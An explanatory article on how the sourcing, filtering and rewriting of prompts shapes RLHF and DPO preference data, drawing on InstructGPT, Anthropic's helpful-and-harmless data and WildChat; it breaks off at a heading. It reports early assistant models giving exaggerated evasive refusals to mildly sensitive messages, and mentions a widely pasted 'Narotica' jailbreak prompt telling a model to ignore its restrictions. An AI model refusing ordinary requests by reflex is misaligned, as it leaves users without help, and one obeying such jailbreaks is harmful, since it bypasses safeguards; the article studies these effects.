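# How the choice, filtering and rewriting of prompts shapes preference data

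## How a prompt enters the training signal

Preference data records which of two responses a judge preferred. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, which is the text a language model responds to, and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The judge may be a labeller, a person paid to rate responses, or a second language model used in place of one.

Developers collect these pairs because a language model that has only had its first training, on web text, just continues whatever text it gets. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows such a model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then fragments about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers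 use preference data for part of that further training, mostly to improve tone, format and judgement. By 2026 they also use a newer method in which a program checks whether, say, a mathematical answer is correct. No program can check whether an email reads well, so developers still depend on somebody's preference for tasks like that.

Prompts determine what the judge sees. If no prompt in the collection asks for help with a resignation letter, nobody rates a response to that request. Lambert writes that prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics for the model", and the same is true of length, clarity and risk. The mix of all these properties in a dataset, or in actual use, is its prompt distribution.

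### From a typed request to an updated model

Suppose somebody types "make this better, its for my boss" into a chat service and pastes in a short email. The service keeps the text, and a developer later adds it to a pool of prompts. A model already trained to answer requests then produces two responses, which differ because sampling involves chance. One corrects only the spelling, while the other rewrites the whole email in a formal style. A labeller reads the request and both responses and marks the formal one as better.

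In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains a reward model on many such pairs. This is usually a language model with an extra output layer, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as an average over preference pairs:

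$$\mathcal{L}_R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi), \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\Delta_\phi$ is the gap between the scores of $y_w$ and $y_l$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of $|\mathcal{D}|$ preference pairs. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The formula relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores.

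If the reward model gives the formal email 1.2 and the light correction 0.2, the gap is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the pair contributes a loss of about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.31.

In the last step the policy, meaning the language model under training, generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters towards responses that score well:

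$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} \left[ \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

The policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

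This step needs prompts but no labels, and the prompts need not be the ones used to train the reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 to train its policy. Only the reward model's set included prompts written by labellers. The $\beta$ term keeps the policy's responses near those on which the reward model is accurate, but it does not protect against prompts unlike any in the reward model's training data.

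Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. They start from the policy that would solve the problem above exactly, which for a given reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left( \frac{1}{\beta} r(x, y) \right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \left( \pi_r(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \right) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the rest into the pairwise loss, with the policy under training in place of $\pi_r$, yields

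$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma \left( s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l) \right), \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The new symbol, $s_\theta(x, y)$, is the score that the policy's own probabilities imply for a response. Before the first update the policy equals the reference, so the fraction is 1 for both responses and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the policy makes the formal email twice as probable as before and the light correction half as probable, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$.

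Neither method trains the policy to write prompts. Lambert explains that developers mask the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns only from the responses, each conditioned on its prompt.

### What the average leaves out

Both losses are averages over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. Sort the prompts into kinds, let $p_k$ be the share of pairs whose prompt is of kind $k$, and let $\mathcal{L}_k$ be the average loss on those pairs. Then

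$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k p_k \, \mathcal{L}_k$$

and a kind of prompt with $p_k = 0$ adds nothing. The model may handle it terribly and the total will not move.

Training also changes the model's behaviour on kinds of prompt that are absent from the data, because the same parameters serve every prompt. Training on emails, for example, will alter the cover letters the model writes. Lambert holds that RLHF carries over to new domains far better than training on example answers alone. That is a reason for some optimism about gaps in the data, but the carry-over has to be tested for each kind of prompt, because a low loss is no evidence about prompts that were not included in the average.

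A second limit is that the pairwise loss trains a reward model to rank responses to the same prompt, but not to compare scores across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Adding 5 to every score for the email request, for example, leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not determine whether an email that scores 3 is better than a piece of code that scores 2, which matters when someone uses scores to decide which prompts to keep.

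### One prompt, four versions

So far $x$ has been a single piece of text. A real pipeline can hold up to four:

- the original prompt, as its author typed it;
- the sampling prompt, which the model saw when it produced the response;
- the rating prompt, against which the judge assessed the response;
- the training prompt, which the developer stores with the response and uses in the update.

In the email example, the original prompt is "make this better, its for my boss". A developer has a model rewrite it as "Rewrite this email to my manager in a formal tone" and samples both responses, a formal rewrite and a light correction, under the new wording. If the labeller also sees the new wording, the formal rewrite wins easily. Storing that preference with the rewritten prompt teaches the policy to follow a clear instruction, whereas storing it with the original teaches the policy to answer a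 vague request with a formal rewrite, although no labeller considered whether the person wanted one. A labeller who saw only the original prompt might have preferred the light correction.

Such splits occur in ordinary datasets. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) added a randomly drawn "principle" to the model's background instructions before each response to get more varied behaviour, so the sampling prompt included text that the original prompt did not. Lambert describes a way to teach models to obey precise constraints. For example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish twice, but only once requires each sentence to start with "g". The developer then stores both poems under the prompt that includes the requirement, and the poem written without it becomes the rejected response.

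### Choosing, filtering and rewriting

Developers can change the prompts in a dataset by choosing a different source, dropping some prompts according to a rule (prompt filtering), or replacing prompts with edited versions (prompt rewriting).

Cui and colleagues both chose and filtered their prompts. They took all of TruthfulQA and the training part of FalseQA, two question sets aimed at truthfulness. They drew 10,000 prompts each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The rest came from FLAN, a large compilation of language tasks, from which they removed overly long prompts. ShareGPT supplied nearly a third of the resulting 63,967 prompts, a share fixed before any model responded. A source can also contain prompts that have already been rewritten. Evol-Instruct, for example, consists largely of prompts that a language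 model made more complicated.

In the sum above, the choice of source sets the shares $p_k$. A filter sets some of them to zero and scales up the others. For example, if a fifth of the prompts are vague and a filter removes them, the share of every remaining kind rises by a quarter. A filter cannot add a kind of prompt that the source lacked. Rewriting is harder to detect from outside. Rewriting the vague prompts instead would also eliminate the vague requests, but the dataset would keep its size and topics, so a table of topics would show no change.

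### Garbage in, garbage out, in two senses

People invoke the old programmers' proverb for two opposite worries about prompts.

Underspecified prompts, which leave out what a judge would need to tell which response their author wants, weaken ratings. Suppose a fraction $q$ of labellers would prefer one response, say a formal email, to the other. The reward model's expected loss on that comparison is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals $q$, so the gap it learns is $\log(q/(1-q))$. With 90% agreement, the gap is about 2.2. If labellers split evenly because the prompt gives them nothing to go on, the gap is zero and the reward model learns to score the two responses equally. This is a reason to discard underspecified prompts, but not every prompt that draws poor responses. Lambert points out that models can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong, provided that the label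 is sound.

The other worry is that prompts made too clean misrepresent real use. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) observe in *WildChat* that expert-curated collections usually differ in distribution from real interactions and often stop after a single exchange. On this view, tidy prompts are the bad data, because they train a model for users unlike the real ones. The evenly split vote could also be accurate, since a gap of zero is right if half of the people who type that request want only a light correction.

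Filtering out vague prompts reduces errors in the terms $\mathcal{L}_k$, which is the first worry, but distorts the weights $p_k$, which is the second. An argument that considers only one of these effects therefore does little to settle whether to filter.

### Datasets and tests in common use

Nine names come up often in the research on prompts. The first four are datasets, the next four are tests, and the last is a reward model.

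- WildChat: about one million conversations with ChatGPT models, which Zhao and colleagues gathered by offering free access in return for consent to publish.
- LMSYS-Chat-1M: one million conversations with 25 models, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected on their own free website.
- UltraFeedback: the 63,967 prompts described above, with four responses each and scores from GPT-4.
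- HelpSteer2: a preference dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with ratings by people.
- AlpacaEval 2: a judge model compares a model's responses with a baseline's, and the main result is a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer responses.
- Arena-Hard: the same kind of comparison on difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models.
- WildBench: difficult requests from real users, taken from WildChat conversations that Zhao and colleagues held back for the purpose.
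- MT-Bench: two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to mathematics, with GPT-4 as the grader.
- ArmoRM: a public reward model that scores a response on several qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain no preference pairs, but researchers use them as sources of prompts. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts and having better models write new answers. Neither dataset is a neutral sample of how people use chatbots. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which visitors probe and compare models. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024, because the later months contain huge spikes of mostly non-conversational traffic.

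Test prompts are also selected. For an early version of Arena-Hard, Zheng and colleagues kept the 200 prompts they considered most challenging and highest in quality. A model that gains on such a test has improved on hard, well-formed requests, but the score doesn't measure how it handles vague ones like "make this better".

### What developers disclose

Little is public about the prompts behind leading models. Lambert states that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and its collection methods. The largest recent releases of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. He also reports that the balance between human and machine ratings in the latest models is unknown, and that the leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

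Companies often buy preference data from vendors, and according to Lambert, the default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish it. In his example of a small contract, the buyer pays about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks and should expect to discard much of the early data. Companies with popular chat services also have their own users' prompts, but Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that these companies often withhold them for competitive reasons.

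Reward models have become somewhat easier to inspect. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had seldom released them or evaluated them rigorously. Researchers can now download several, including ArmoRM. Outsiders still cannot see the prompts and ratings inside commercial systems, so they have to study the effects of prompts using public datasets, often with a model as the judge, and cannot check whether the largest developers see the same effects.

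## The first assistant datasets: InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Two papers from 2022 describe their prompts in more detail than the leading companies now publish. Ouyang and colleagues turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar project at Anthropic. The models were weak by today's standards, and developers have since replaced much of the method. The papers are still worth reading closely because the researchers tried to trace particular flaws in their models' behavior back to the prompts, and in Anthropic's case they largely succeeded.

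### Writing prompts before customers sent any

OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 through its API or the Playground, a web page for trying out models. They seldom gave it instructions, and more often wrote the beginning of a document for the model to continue. Someone who wanted baby names, for example, might type a heading, list Alfred and Theo as the first two items, and stop at number three. Ouyang and colleagues needed requests but were receiving few, so they asked labellers to write three kinds of prompt.

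For plain prompts, labellers made up any task they liked, provided the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets marked positive or negative. The researchers could build $K$ training prompts from $K$ examples by holding back each example in turn as the question and putting the other $K-1$ in front of it. User-based prompts, the most realistic of the labellers' prompts, started from applications to join the API's waiting list, in which people had explained what they wanted the model for. To keep the applicants anonymous, one labeller summarised the applications as vague descriptions of tasks, and labellers then wrote prompts from those descriptions rather than from the applications themselves.

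OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on example answers to such prompts and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers began giving it instructions on the Playground, and their prompts became the main source for later versions. Whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, they saw an alert that OpenAI could train on what they typed. The researchers left out prompts from customers' finished products because consent was harder to obtain there. The customers' prompts therefore come from people trying out a model, and for most of the project those people had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

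### Which prompts reached the labellers

Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the customers' prompts by checking for long shared openings. They capped each user at 200 prompts, although an appendix gives the cap as roughly 200 per organization. They also dropped training prompts that contained personal information.

Each rule shifts the shares $p_k$ from the previous section. The search for shared openings mostly catches templates that a customer reuses with different inputs. The cap stops a few heavy users from dominating. The privacy filter probably removes more real emails and CVs than requests for poems. The remaining prompts were fairly spread out across customers. The 31,144 used to train the policy averaged six per customer, so they came from about 5,200 customers.

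Labellers then filtered the prompts further. The researchers asked them to do their best to work out what the writer of a prompt wanted, but to skip it if the task was very unclear. Labellers were also generally supposed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Some milder vagueness remained, and labellers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. "Make this better, its for my boss" would probably have been kept, because the task is clear enough even if the tone isn't. The instructions for the final evaluation counted it as helpful to ask for clarification when a request was too confusing, but the skip rule removed exactly the prompts on which labellers could have rewarded that. If those prompts had been kept, though, labellers would have had to guess what the writer wanted.

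The three stages of training drew on very different mixtures:

| Training stage | What people did with each prompt | Written by labellers | From customers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised training | Wrote an example answer | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Ranked four to nine responses | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Policy (reinforcement learning) | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

Labellers' prompts made up 89% of the first set, 20% of the second and none of the third. The 89% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers made several prompts from a single few-shot instruction by using different sets of examples.

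Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt at once and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. A prompt with nine ranked responses therefore counts no more than a prompt with four, and $p_k$ is a share of prompts, not of pairs.

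In the supervised set, labellers' prompts were also longer than customers' prompts, with a median of 324 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) compared with 67, and a mean of 437 compared with 153. The example answers to labellers' prompts were shorter, with a median of 18 tokens compared with 39 for customers' prompts. Few-shot prompts account for at least part of both differences, since they contain many examples and may ask for a single word in reply.

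Labellers also sorted the customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---:|
| Generation (stories, adverts, emails) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

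A language classifier put about 96% of the whole dataset in English, and the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% or more.

### The comparison with FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues used the table of uses to argue against training on the public collections of language tasks that researchers then favoured, such as FLAN and T0, which attach a written instruction to every task. They trained one copy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Labellers then compared the models' responses to customers' prompts with those of a supervised baseline, the same GPT-3 trained only on the roughly 13,000 example answers.

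InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with that baseline. The FLAN model won 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

The researchers offer two explanations. Public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%. It is also hard to make a public collection as varied as the prompts people type.

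The direct comparison can't establish either explanation, because InstructGPT differed from the FLAN and T0 models in its training method as well as its data. InstructGPT's training included reinforcement learning against a reward model, whereas the other two were trained only to imitate example answers. The supervised baseline was also trained only by imitation, so it makes the fairer comparison. Excluding ties, it beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73% of the time, with roughly one-eightieth as many training examples.

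The formula $\log(q/(1-q))$ from the previous section roughly measures how much this correction matters. It puts InstructGPT about 1.0 above the baseline and the baseline about 0.9 above the FLAN model, so around half of InstructGPT's lead over FLAN arose after the supervised stage. This split is only approximate, because the two gaps together imply an 87% win rate for InstructGPT over the FLAN model, while the measured rate was 78%.

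Even the fairer comparison mixes the effect of the prompts with that of the answers. OpenAI's labellers wrote the baseline's answers under the researchers' guidance, while FLAN and T0 supplied answers from existing datasets. To isolate the effect of the prompts, the researchers would have had to ask labellers to answer FLAN's prompts too. The result is also not evidence that real users' prompts work better than ones written by labellers, because labellers wrote 89% of the baseline's prompts. The median answer to those prompts was only 18 tokens long, so the baseline had little training in long, open-ended writing, which weakens the first explanation.

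Still, a million tidy public examples trained a worse assistant than 13,000 purpose-made ones. Ouyang and colleagues expected the most broadly capable model to train on both kinds of data, a mixture that UltraFeedback supplied a year later.

### False premises and rare languages

Ouyang and colleagues prompted InstructGPT with the question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" The output began with the claim that there was no clear answer but many theories, including that eating a sock may help the brain out of its altered state or refuel the body after a demanding activity. It ended with the caveat that no hard evidence supported any of these theories.

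The researchers suspected that the model accepted false premises because few training prompts contained them and it generalized poorly to those that did. They thought that deliberately collecting prompts on which the model fails could greatly reduce the problem, but they did not test this. A test would add false-premise prompts to the training data, hold everything else fixed and count how often the model still accepted the premise.

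Their own paper suggests at least two other causes. They attribute InstructGPT's habit of hedging to their instruction that labellers should reward humility, and the sock answer hedges throughout. Labellers also put helpfulness above truthfulness while rating the training data. The researchers reversed that order only for the final evaluation, and only the published instructions for that stage tell labellers that a response to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should refute the premise. Even if the training data had contained more such questions, labellers following the earlier priorities might still have preferred answers that accepted the premise.

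Another observation in the same paper fits poorly with the idea that rare prompts lead to bad responses. Code and languages other than English were also rare in the training data, yet InstructGPT could handle both. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French, while GPT-3 produced a list of further story requests. It also explained the purpose of a list in a short Python function, though not quite correctly. It sometimes answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the point and kept no counts, so the evidence is anecdotal, like the sock example.

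Both observations make sense if the model learned a general habit of doing what the prompt asks. GPT-3's pretraining data already included French and Python, so the model needed only this habit to respond well to prompts in them. The same habit leads to bad responses when a question has a false premise, because a good response has to reject the question as posed. On this reading, leaving a kind of prompt out of the training data does the most harm where the usual behaviour is wrong. This is also a guess, but it explains why adding more ordinary prompts would not have helped.

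Bai and colleagues measured how well RLHF carried over to coding, which their labellers had hardly ever asked about. They applied their usual RLHF to models already trained on Python, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded by running the answers. The larger models improved, but the smaller ones got worse. The gains were modest, and showing the original code model a couple of worked examples did slightly better than RLHF.

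Anthropic also tried some of InstructGPT's published prompts on its own assistant. Asked "Why aren't birds real?", InstructGPT had answered that birds are not made of flesh and blood but of feathers, bones and organs. Anthropic's model replied that birds are very real animals and that it did not understand the question. It also said it did not understand "Why are liberals so stupid?" or a question about how to get rid of homeless people. Some of what looks like a check on the premise, which would fix the sock problem, may therefore have been a stock evasion of the kind Anthropic's data had often produced.

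### Anthropic's two tasks

In Anthropic's project, labellers wrote the prompts and rated the replies in one sitting. A labeller typed a message, read two replies, rated how strongly they preferred one over the other, and continued the conversation from the preferred reply. Each conversation yielded about four comparisons. The prompt for each comparison is the whole conversation up to that point, so every choice also helped determine the next prompt.

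This arrangement removes one difficulty that OpenAI's labellers faced, because the person judging a reply had written the request and knew what it meant. The drawback is that nobody needed the answers to these requests.

The labellers worked on two separate tasks. For helpfulness, they asked the model for advice, information or help with a piece of text, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults, they tried to provoke the model into offensive or dangerous replies and chose the *more harmful* of the two. In training, the less harmful reply then counted as the better one.

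A few dozen people supplied most of the prompts. Early on, about 20 labellers produced some 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues kept labellers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not screen for the quality of the ratings, and when they checked later, labellers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. They also discouraged repetition, which they suspected drove experienced labellers towards increasingly esoteric topics.

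The data came in three batches, as the models answering the labellers got better:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base | A model with only light preparation, called context distillation | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several replies, usually 16, as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated roughly every week | 22,000 | 0 |

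Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the labeller had marked only the weakest preference. Since they took prompts for training the policy from the same data, a conversation turn that produced two equally good replies was missing from both the comparisons and the policy's prompts. They then showed a language model about ten good queries and had it write more like them. This produced 369,000 prompts, which they added to 137,000 from the labellers' conversations, so nearly three quarters of the policy's training prompts were a model's imitations of what labellers had asked. They report that the policy learned about equally efficiently from both kinds.

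Which model labellers prefer can depend on who wrote the test prompts. When labellers judged helpfulness in their own conversations, they preferred the policy trained only on helpfulness to the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to write exemplary conversations, and had labellers compare the writers' replies with those of the two policies. Labellers preferred the replies of the policy trained on both tasks to the writers' 56% of the time, and those of the helpfulness-only policy 51% of the time, which reverses the order. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a difference between the writers' prompts and the labellers' usual ones, and considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions".

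### Where the evasive replies came from

Early in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the red-teaming data.

A reply such as "I can't answer that" is usually enough to score well on a red-teaming prompt. The policy only has to recognize a harmful request, which is far easier than learning to be useful across thousands of topics. Training therefore pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness lagged behind. The reward scores are consistent with this explanation. The policy's replies to red-teaming prompts scored near the top of the range found in the labellers' data, while its replies to helpfulness prompts scored in the middle.

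A separate experiment confirms that the two sets of prompts were easy to tell apart. The researchers measured how far each prompt lay from the helpfulness data in the model's internal representation, without using any harmful examples. At best, a random red-teaming prompt lay further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94%. When the sets are this distinct, a policy can learn a different manner for each, and may then respond to a sad or angry message from a harmless user as if it were a red-teaming prompt. The researchers suggested that labellers doing the helpfulness task try requests that only seemed bad, such as making an email full of curses friendly.

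The second part of the explanation is that some kinds of reply were missing from the data. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. If a labeller asks how to rob a bank, one reply might ask what has gone wrong with the person's finances, while the other offers a plan. The labeller, following instructions, picks the plan. That first comparison is still useful for training, because the gentle reply counts as the better one. But the conversation continues from the plan, so the next pair might be a detailed plan and a vaguer one, and the reward model learns to prefer the vaguer. The researchers write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful query looked like.

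Another possible reason, based on the table of batches, is that nearly all the red-teaming comparisons came from the weakest model and none came from the RLHF policies, which were the most likely to produce a skilful reply.

One of the paper's examples shows the contrast. A man asks how to poison his girlfriend. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model of the same period, tells him not to and opens a conversation by asking what the problem is. Anthropic's final model also gives a harmless reply, but it only apologizes and says that, as an automated assistant, it is unable to provide that information.

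The researchers first tried to fix the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and they report that this partly worked. For future work, they recommended having labellers choose the best reply to a harmful request. They had tried something similar and found that labellers made mistakes, because it is confusing to provoke a model while rewarding it for not being provoked.

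Their reward model experiments show that changing the shares has limits. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, with mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all red-teaming data. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance (50%) on the other. This is the case $p_k = 0$ from the previous section, but here the missing data left the model systematically preferring the wrong reply instead of merely guessing. The prompts were only partly responsible, because labellers also looked for different things in the two tasks.

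In a variant, the researchers kept the data fixed and multiplied the red-teaming part of the loss by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{red-team}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ works much like adding copies of the red-teaming prompts. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. Larger models seem better able to learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the exact proportions of the data matter less for them. Changing $\lambda$ cannot add the skilful replies that were missing from the data.

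### What changed soon afterwards

Anthropic's next step, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human ratings of helpfulness but replaced human harm labels with feedback from a model. Its stated aim was an assistant that is harmless without being evasive, and labellers preferred the result to models trained on the earlier human harm data. This supports the diagnosis that the old labels were at fault, though the training method also changed.

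For *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta also had its labellers write the prompts. Each labeller wrote a prompt and then chose the better of two responses from different versions of the model. Meta told those working on safety to concentrate on adversarial prompts. The labellers made over 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety together. Unlike Anthropic's red-teamers, they chose the response they preferred, and the researchers discarded any pair in which a labeller had picked an unsafe response over a safe one.

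## How real users' prompts differ from prompts written for training

Anthropic's and Meta's labellers wrote prompts because it was their job, and they didn't need the answers. Their prompts may therefore differ from ordinary users' prompts in form, topic, clarity and intent. Researchers have measured some of these differences much better than others. Differences in form are the easiest to establish, because a program can count words and question marks. Measuring topic requires a set of categories, and different categories give different results. To judge clarity and intent, a researcher has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

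### Who used WildChat

Much of the evidence on real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of conversations with two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues hosted both on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. From April 2023 to May 2024, people could use them without an account after clicking through two consent screens. The conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses, 22% of them in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

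The researchers give several reasons why these users were unusual. Most visitors to Hugging Face probably work in IT, and people had shared links to the chatbots on Reddit forums. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration. The consent screens probably put off others, since someone with an email to their boss might not want it published.

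At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and both flagged 3.7%. The researchers checked examples that only one classifier had caught and found that most were toxic, so the 3.7% figure leaves out many toxic messages. One of the classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool, put nearly 89% of the toxic messages in its sexual category. Some users had copied their prompts from the internet. For example, 211 users pasted, a total of 3,903 times, the same "Narotica" prompt, which tells the model to ignore its restrictions and write explicit stories.

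Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five other datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Mean tokens per user message | Share in English | Toxic user messages |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | All | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | All | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourcing | 33 | 56% | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | 94 | 92% | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free chatbot site | 70 | 78% | 3.08% |
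| WildChat | Visitors to a free chatbot site | 296 | 53% | 6.05% |

The toxicity figures come from OpenAI's tool alone, and the one for LMSYS-Chat-1M is based on a sample of only 1,000 examples. Experts and models wrote almost no toxic prompts. But ShareGPT's prompts also come from real users, and its rate is lower than the crowdsourced set's, perhaps because people rarely share their worst conversations. The toxicity rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers collect real prompts, and none of these rates describes users in general.

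### Near-identical prompts

A large part of WildChat consists of prompts that put new text into the same template, for instance to have it translated or to pick out the names in it, rather than conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a paper by Cornell and Microsoft researchers, traced the spikes in the later release, WildChat-4.8M, to these prompts. The researchers removed IP addresses with more than 161 conversations, along with those that several people seemed to share. These 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of all addresses, had produced 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of all conversations.

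Requests for prompts to use in Midjourney, an image generator, also made up a large percentage of WildChat conversations, according to a comparison in *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's analysis of conversations on its own site, Claude.ai.

Researchers who reuse WildChat therefore remove repetitive data first. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates from the English conversations, reducing them from 478,498 to 384,336. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a simpler rule that groups prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group.

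Such rules also discard prompts that people wrote and revised by hand. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used a model to find story requests among 2.6 million English prompts of at least 20 words in WildChat-4.8M. It marked 275,635 prompts (10.8%), although a check against human labels suggests that about a fifth of these were not story requests. They then grouped prompts whose openings shared many three-token sequences. By their counts, about three quarters of the story prompts had at least one near-duplicate, and these prompts came from roughly 2,600 users.

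Many of the groups look like one person revising a request, for example by moving a comic scene from a Canadian sitcom to a Korean family drama. In 94% of cases, the most similar earlier version of a prompt was in a different conversation, so users mostly started a new conversation with the edited prompt. A limit of five prompts per opening would discard most of a long series of revisions, just as it discards a script's output. But without a limit, a few thousand enthusiasts would supply most of the fiction in the dataset, and 43.5% of the story prompts are sexually explicit or otherwise crude, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole.

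### Topics

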